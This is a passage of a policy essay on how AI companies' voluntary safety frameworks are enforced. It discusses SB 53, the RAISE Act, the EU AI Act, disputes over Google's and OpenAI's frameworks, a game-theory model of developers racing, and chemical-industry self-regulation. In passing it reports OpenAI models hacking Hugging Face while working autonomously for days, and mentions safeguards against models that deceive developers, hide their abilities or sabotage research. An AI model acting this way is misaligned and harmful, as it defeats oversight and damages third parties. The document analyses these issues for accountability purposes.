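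Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, OpenAI would owe $1 billion. According to Stan, the state also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until independent monitors have verified the company's safeguards. That would be a stronger duty than OpenAI accepted in the accord. The states still have to prove their allegations, and most of them concern harm to users rather than safety frameworks. But such claims can lead to large settlements. Meta had already agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

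### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

In a deception case, the state has to show that a broken promise was likely to mislead consumers. California has a more direct route under SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Fortune (2026) gives the revenue threshold for large developers as $500 million a year.

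The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

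SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but lets the company choose its thresholds and safeguards. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature originally passed.

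The EU's AI Office has more power. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the market. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
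|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the safeguards are? | The company | The company | The company, within the Act's duties and, if it signs, the code's measures |
| Who enforces? | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

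A developer that signs the EU code and then ignores one of its measures breaks the law only if it also fails to meet the duty in the Act behind that measure. But signing affects how the office judges the developer, because officials can start from the code's measures instead of a method the company designed itself. The Commission also has to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

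### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all new significant public releases of its models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a report. Google published a short model card about three weeks later and added fuller results on severe risks near the end of April.

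Google replied that this was an "experimental" version and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. The dispute was therefore about whether an experimental version counts as a public release. On an ordinary reading it does, since members of the public were already using the model and the label would not have changed any danger it posed. But the pledge set no deadline for the report, so even a reader who rejected Google's distinction couldn't show that three or five weeks was too late, only that customers had used the model without the information in the meantime.

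Google faced no penalty, but in August 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which also lack a publication deadline. A promise to publish "on or before the day anyone outside the company can use the model" would have settled both disputes.

Google had a similar dispute a year later over its own framework, which commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. Google later added that it had run further safety tests, and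 a week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Even if that inference is wrong, Google's answer does not settle the dispute, because the framework refers to performance, and a score more than two and a half times as high looks material whichever model produced it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

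OpenAI's dispute in February 2026 was more serious because SB 53 was already in force. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards for a model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project read these as including protections against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released it without the required misalignment safeguards and therefore broke California law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

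OpenAI defended itself in a note in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that the model had such autonomy.

Outside readers had mostly understood the framework differently. When OpenAI published it in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably". That reading supports the Midas Project, but the "probably" gives OpenAI some support too, because it shows that a careful reader had doubts long before the company had a reason to exploit them. Nolan quotes a post on X in which Nathan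 Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous.

OpenAI's narrower reading still left the factual question of whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. But the same document contains some evidence of such autonomy. OpenAI writes that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. These results make it harder to rule out that the model could sustain a secret plan of its own, though they don't prove that it could.

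OpenAI also treated cyber capability and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High, but classified it as High because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it accepted a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

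The company had some protection. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledges that this would not have been enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases its model. If a court considered the case, the result might depend on whose reading of the framework it accepted. Under the FTC's approach to deception, a company is liable when one reasonable reading of its claim is false, whatever the company meant. But that approach protects consumers, few of whom will have read the framework. A court applying SB 53 might be more reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear duty.

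The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so they seemed to meet both of OpenAI's conditions. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports a further dispute over whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, whose definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels". Johnston thought a plain reading covered the attack, but accepted that the phrase might require a model to find more severe flaws than those used in it. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

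A numeric threshold can narrow a dispute over whether a company kept its promise without ending it. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. The score was clearly above the threshold, so xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Stating which models the threshold covered would have removed that defence.

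### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can break the law by departing from its framework, it has a reason to put less in the framework. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework, written for the new law, as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

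This comparison is useful because both documents came from one company facing the same competitors, so competition can't easily explain why the legally binding one promised less. But the comparison covers only one company, and a document written for a particular law will naturally concentrate on what that law requires. Gallagher also works with the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules.

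OpenAI too has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses both California's measure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the EU's term "systemic risk", which suggests that OpenAI wrote it with both laws in mind. Having a second document does not show that OpenAI reduced its promises.

The changes over time are even harder to attribute to liability:

| Change in wording | Timing | Another explanation |
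|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | April 2025, before SB 53 became law | Competition |
| OpenAI said misalignment safeguards required long-range autonomy as well as High cyber capability | February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect | OpenAI says this was its original meaning |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | February 2026 | Competition, ambiguous tests and slow action by governments |

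Competition probably explains Anthropic's change better than SB 53 does. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic had mainly feared SB 53, it could have weakened only its compliance document and kept its voluntary promise to pause, though that promise might still have exposed it to a deception claim.

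Vague wording was also in use before SB 53 took effect. Months earlier, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework's wording did not commit OpenAI to any such practice.

The size of the penalty also affects how much a company gains by keeping a promise vague. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and the state has a 50% chance of proving the breach if the promise is specific but only a 5% chance if it is vague. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000 for the specific promise and $10,000 for the vague one. The $90,000 difference hardly matters to a company that Gallagher says is valued at $730 billion. With a maximum fine of $600 million, the vague promise would save the company $54 million.

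Besides risking fines, a company that is sued has to hand over documents and explain itself in public. But considering the fines alone, SB 53 gives companies little reason to promise less. The EU's penalties would give them much more reason to do so if they could freely choose the wording of their duties.

### A legal minimum on content

Companies can't choose the content of their frameworks as freely in the EU, because the Act imposes duties and the code sets out detailed measures for meeting them. A state law could also fix part of a framework's content. Legislators could require every framework to state, for each serious danger, a measurable threshold, the safeguard that follows and the name of whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A company would then gain nothing by leaving these out, since the omission would be a violation.

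This would remove the gain from vagueness only for the items on the list. A company might still set thresholds that no model was likely to reach. If xAI had set its limit at 99% instead of 50%, it would have met a duty to publish a number without restricting any model it wanted to release. Someone outside the company would have to judge whether each threshold was reasonable, or set a minimum standard.

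The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed content may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards but objects to letting companies write the standards they have to follow. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for financial reporting under the oversight of a federal regulator. A similar body for AI could revise a threshold without waiting for a new law, though it would need experts whose income did not depend on the companies.

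A minimum would also make audits more useful. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), but an audit is still easy to pass if the promises it checks are undemanding.

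Some companies may now accept a stricter law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune that a stricter law could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A company that asks for a minimum standard will also find it harder to object to one later.

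### Pressure from outside the courts

The White House accord has no penalties, so for now its signatories mostly face pressure from people other than regulators. Investors became more important to Anthropic when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It told them that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Investors can also bring claims against a company that misleads them about its safety practices, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to compare its published promises with what staff do.

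Employees can draw attention to a risk by leaving. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A resignation like this doesn't by itself show that a company broke a commitment. Journalists can press a company for a specific answer, as Nolan did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but the company can decline to give one, as OpenAI did in July.

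Customers can make a promise enforceable by putting it into a contract. A bank could buy access to a model on condition that the developer publishes its audit report by a certain date, and could end the contract or claim money if the report is late. The bank would not have to prove that anyone was deceived. This works best for large customers, since an individual who pays a monthly subscription cannot negotiate the terms.

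Companies can also agree on consequences in advance. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) proposes that companies and civil society groups jointly define and enforce penalties for missed standards, alongside deadlines, interim reports and independent audits. As a modest first penalty, the six signatories of the White House accord could require a company that misses a deadline to publish the reason within a week and let its auditor publish a response.

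## How stricter terms change who signs

A company that dislikes an audit clause or a penalty can refuse to sign. Drafters who tighten a commitment therefore risk losing signatories, who may include the companies that most need restraint. A developer that already publishes its audit reports gives up almost nothing by promising to do so, but a developer with no auditor would have to hire one, fix the faults the auditor found and show its customers the results.

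Suppose ten developers' models cause 100 intrusions a year in total, and drafters can choose one of three versions of a monitoring clause. For the last column, suppose also that three careful developers account for two intrusions each, four average ones for ten each and three careless ones for 18 each, and that the careful ones are the most willing to sign. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Signatories | Cut by each signatory | Intrusions prevented if all ten are alike | Intrusions prevented if careful developers sign first |
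|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 7 | 30% | 21 | 14 |
| Strict | 3 | 60% | 18 | 4 |

The medium version does best in both cases. The strict version does well if the developers are alike. But if only the careful ones sign it, it prevents fewer intrusions than the loose version, because they account for just six of the 100.

Companies can also benefit from a commitment without signing it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, adds that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. If an AI accord reassured the public or delayed a law, a developer that stayed out would benefit too, but only the signatories would pay for the audits.

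### A model of developers in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when developers would make and keep safety promises. In its model, two developers race towards a large prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which reduce its payoff by 1, and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at speed 1.5. The two also share a market benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds.

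The prize is 10,000, and a careful developer needs 100 rounds to reach it. Developers that finish together split the prize. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. If *p* is its chance of avoiding one, the average payoffs per round are:

| Developer's choice | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
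| Skips precautions | 152.4 × *p* | 77 × *p* |

When two developers both take precautions, each receives 50 per round from the prize and 2 from the market, minus 1 for the precautions. If only one of them skips precautions, it finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize.

At a 50% risk of disaster, two developers who both skip precautions get an average payoff of 38.5 each, less than the 51 each would get if both took them. But either could raise its payoff from 51 to 76.2 by skipping precautions while its rival stayed careful. This conflict between individual and collective interest arises when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers learn to take precautions without outside pressure. Below it, the extra speed is worth the risk in the model.

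A regulator could punish everyone who skips precautions, but that would also slow the low-risk races, and nobody may know the risk of a new technology in advance. Han and colleagues instead let developers promise to take precautions before the race starts. The promise holds only if both make it. A developer that breaks it can be slowed down by its rival or by an outside institution, while one that never promised faces no punishment. This gives developers five strategies:

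- Promise, keep the promise if the rival also makes it, and punish a rival that cheats.
- Promise and keep it on the same condition, but leave punishment to others.
- Promise and cheat.
- Refuse to promise and skip precautions openly.
- Refuse to promise but take precautions anyway.

The researchers calculate which strategies prevail in a population of 100 developers, assuming that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. At low risk, most developers refuse to promise and race openly. In the lower part of the conflict range, developers that promise and punish cheats prevail. At higher risks, most take precautions without promising. Voluntary promises backed by punishment therefore do well in all three ranges, whether a rival or an institution does the punishing. Punishing every careless developer does worse, either because it suppresses useful risk-taking or because weak punishment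 leaves too much carelessness in the conflict range.

### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on punishment slowing the cheat more than the punisher. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the honest developer by 0.3, it still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead of the cheat. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops, and some cheats survive in the population.

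The model also assumes that punishers can recognise a breach. If an institution noticed only 40% of the rounds in which a cheat skipped precautions, the cheat's average speed would be 1.1, still higher than an honest developer's. Vague wording could have the same effect, because the institution would often be unable to show that the cheat had broken the promise in a given round.

In the conflict range, developers that refuse to promise gain no advantage over the punishers, because punishers also skip precautions against a rival that refuses. Under most voluntary AI commitments, a signatory is supposed to keep its word whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals comes closest to making a commitment depend on what rivals do. Drafters could make a strict clause take effect only when, for example, five of eight named developers have signed. A careful developer could then sign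 without risking being the only one bound, although any four developers could block the clause by refusing to sign.

The model's most important assumption for AI safety is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable in the model. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, and the other numbers stayed the same, a race between two developers would do more harm than good once the risk passed about 3%. Letting companies opt out would then be much harder to defend, since a developer that never signed could endanger everyone else without punishment.

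Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more than two developers. But the developers in their model learn over many races by copying what succeeds, while real companies may get only one attempt at the most dangerous AI systems. The model gives a good reason to attach penalties to promises, but it can't show how many companies would accept those penalties.

### Responsible Care and its dirtier members

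The American chemical industry created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered inputs, much as the White House accord's December deadlines do. Each company set its own targets, so it could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

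Members assessed themselves every year, and no outsider had to check their reports. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. AI companies that wanted to fine one another for broken promises might face the same obstacle.

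King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The self-regulation programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known firms. After an accident, a dirty firm could defend itself by citing its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. The problem with strict terms is reversed when a commitment requires little and nobody checks compliance, because the worst performers may then have the most to gain from signing.

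Members of Responsible Care did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. Few firms joined or left during the period, so that control made an effect hard to detect. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that the programme did not cause.

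The industry later tightened Responsible Care. The programme's defenders reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. A loose programme can therefore become stricter after companies have joined, at least when leaving would also mean losing their place in the trade association.

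### ISO 14001 and outside audits

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also lets companies set many of their own goals. A certified facility has to review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws. But outside auditors check certified facilities every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

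Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7% of the year, or 25 days. Facilities with mixed compliance records were almost twice as likely to join as those that had always complied or never complied, perhaps because they had something to gain and could meet the standard at a reasonable cost.

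| | Responsible Care, as studied | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The company itself | Outside auditors, every year |
| Penalty for a breach | Expulsion, never used | No clear penalty |
| Most likely to join | Firms dirtier than others in their sector | Facilities with mixed compliance records |
| Result | No faster fall in toxic emissions | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |

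Outside audits are the clearest difference between the programmes. Neither relied on expulsion in practice, although a facility at least risks losing its certificate if it has to renew it every year. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the audits prevented deliberate shirking, and the managers and regulators they interviewed often said so too, but the study did not test this explanation directly.

The estimate of 25 days also depends heavily on how the researchers corrected for which facilities chose to join. They report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average, and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The two studies also measured different things, and a facility can comply with the law without reducing its emissions. The comparison therefore supports outside audits but doesn't prove that an audit would have made Responsible Care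 effective.

### Who signed which AI commitments

Strictness alone does not decide which AI companies sign a commitment, since companies that accepted a demanding text have not always accepted an easier one.

| Company | White House pledges of 2023 | EU code of practice | White House accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
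| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signed |

Meta fits the theory best, since it refused the long EU code and signed the short American accord. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests he chose terms few companies would reject.

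xAI fits less well, because the one chapter it accepted contains the EU code's most demanding safety measures. The company said that the copyright provisions overreached and that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It seems to have objected to what the duties covered more than to how strict they were.

Microsoft's and Amazon's choices are the hardest to explain by the strictness of the terms. Both signed the EU code but not the much less detailed accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have given a public reason. They may have had too little time to study the draft, disliked a text that a competitor had written, or seen little to gain from signing.

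These cases can't isolate the effect of strictness, because the EU code and the accord differ in legal backing, subject, author and political setting as well as length. Researchers would learn more if drafters offered the same companies two versions of one clause, or tightened a signed commitment and watched who left. The accord's December deadlines come close to the second test. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the same six companies at the December meeting, so no company left over the first deadlines. But the first steps were easy, and leaving after two months would have attracted a lot of attention.

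### Signing under pressure

Refusing a commitment can be costly even when it is legally voluntary. Suppose signing would cost a developer $10 million and earn it goodwill worth $4 million, so it would not sign. Now suppose that not signing also carried a 20% chance of a government order that would cost the developer $50 million. If signing would remove that risk, it would save the developer another $10 million on average. The total benefit would then be $14 million, and the developer would sign.

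The threat of government action is most effective at getting companies to sign when it targets individual companies. If the alternative is a law that covers every developer, one more signature barely changes the chance that the law will pass, so each company would rather leave signing to its rivals. A company threatened with an order against its own models has more reason to sign, as long as signing makes the order less likely.

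The American nuclear industry combined self-regulation with the threat of government action. King and Lenox cite research that credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Government regulation also limited competition between the institute's members, an advantage that an AI industry body would lack. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly describes successful programmes in general as using pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

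The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act against individual AI developers. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month also called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

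A developer that saw a rival lose its best models for 19 days would have a strong reason to grant early access, even though no law required it. The same pressure may have encouraged companies to sign the September accord. The president opposed federal legislation, so the signatories had less to fear from Congress than from another order by his administration. But Anthropic had already signed most of the available voluntary commitments when the government acted against it. If signing doesn't protect a company, the threat of an order is a weaker reason to sign.

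Courts could also put pressure on companies that don't sign. Wildeford notes that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers monitored their models for intrusions, a developer that did not could find it harder to defend itself after an accident, whether or not it had signed anything. Drafters therefore have a reason to accept somewhat easier terms if many more developers will follow them.

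Pressure can get companies to join an arrangement without making its terms measurable. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose details of its access framework, so outsiders can't check what companies have promised or whether they are doing it. The government could publish the terms and a list of participating companies without revealing any test results. Companies deciding whether to join would then know what their rivals had accepted.
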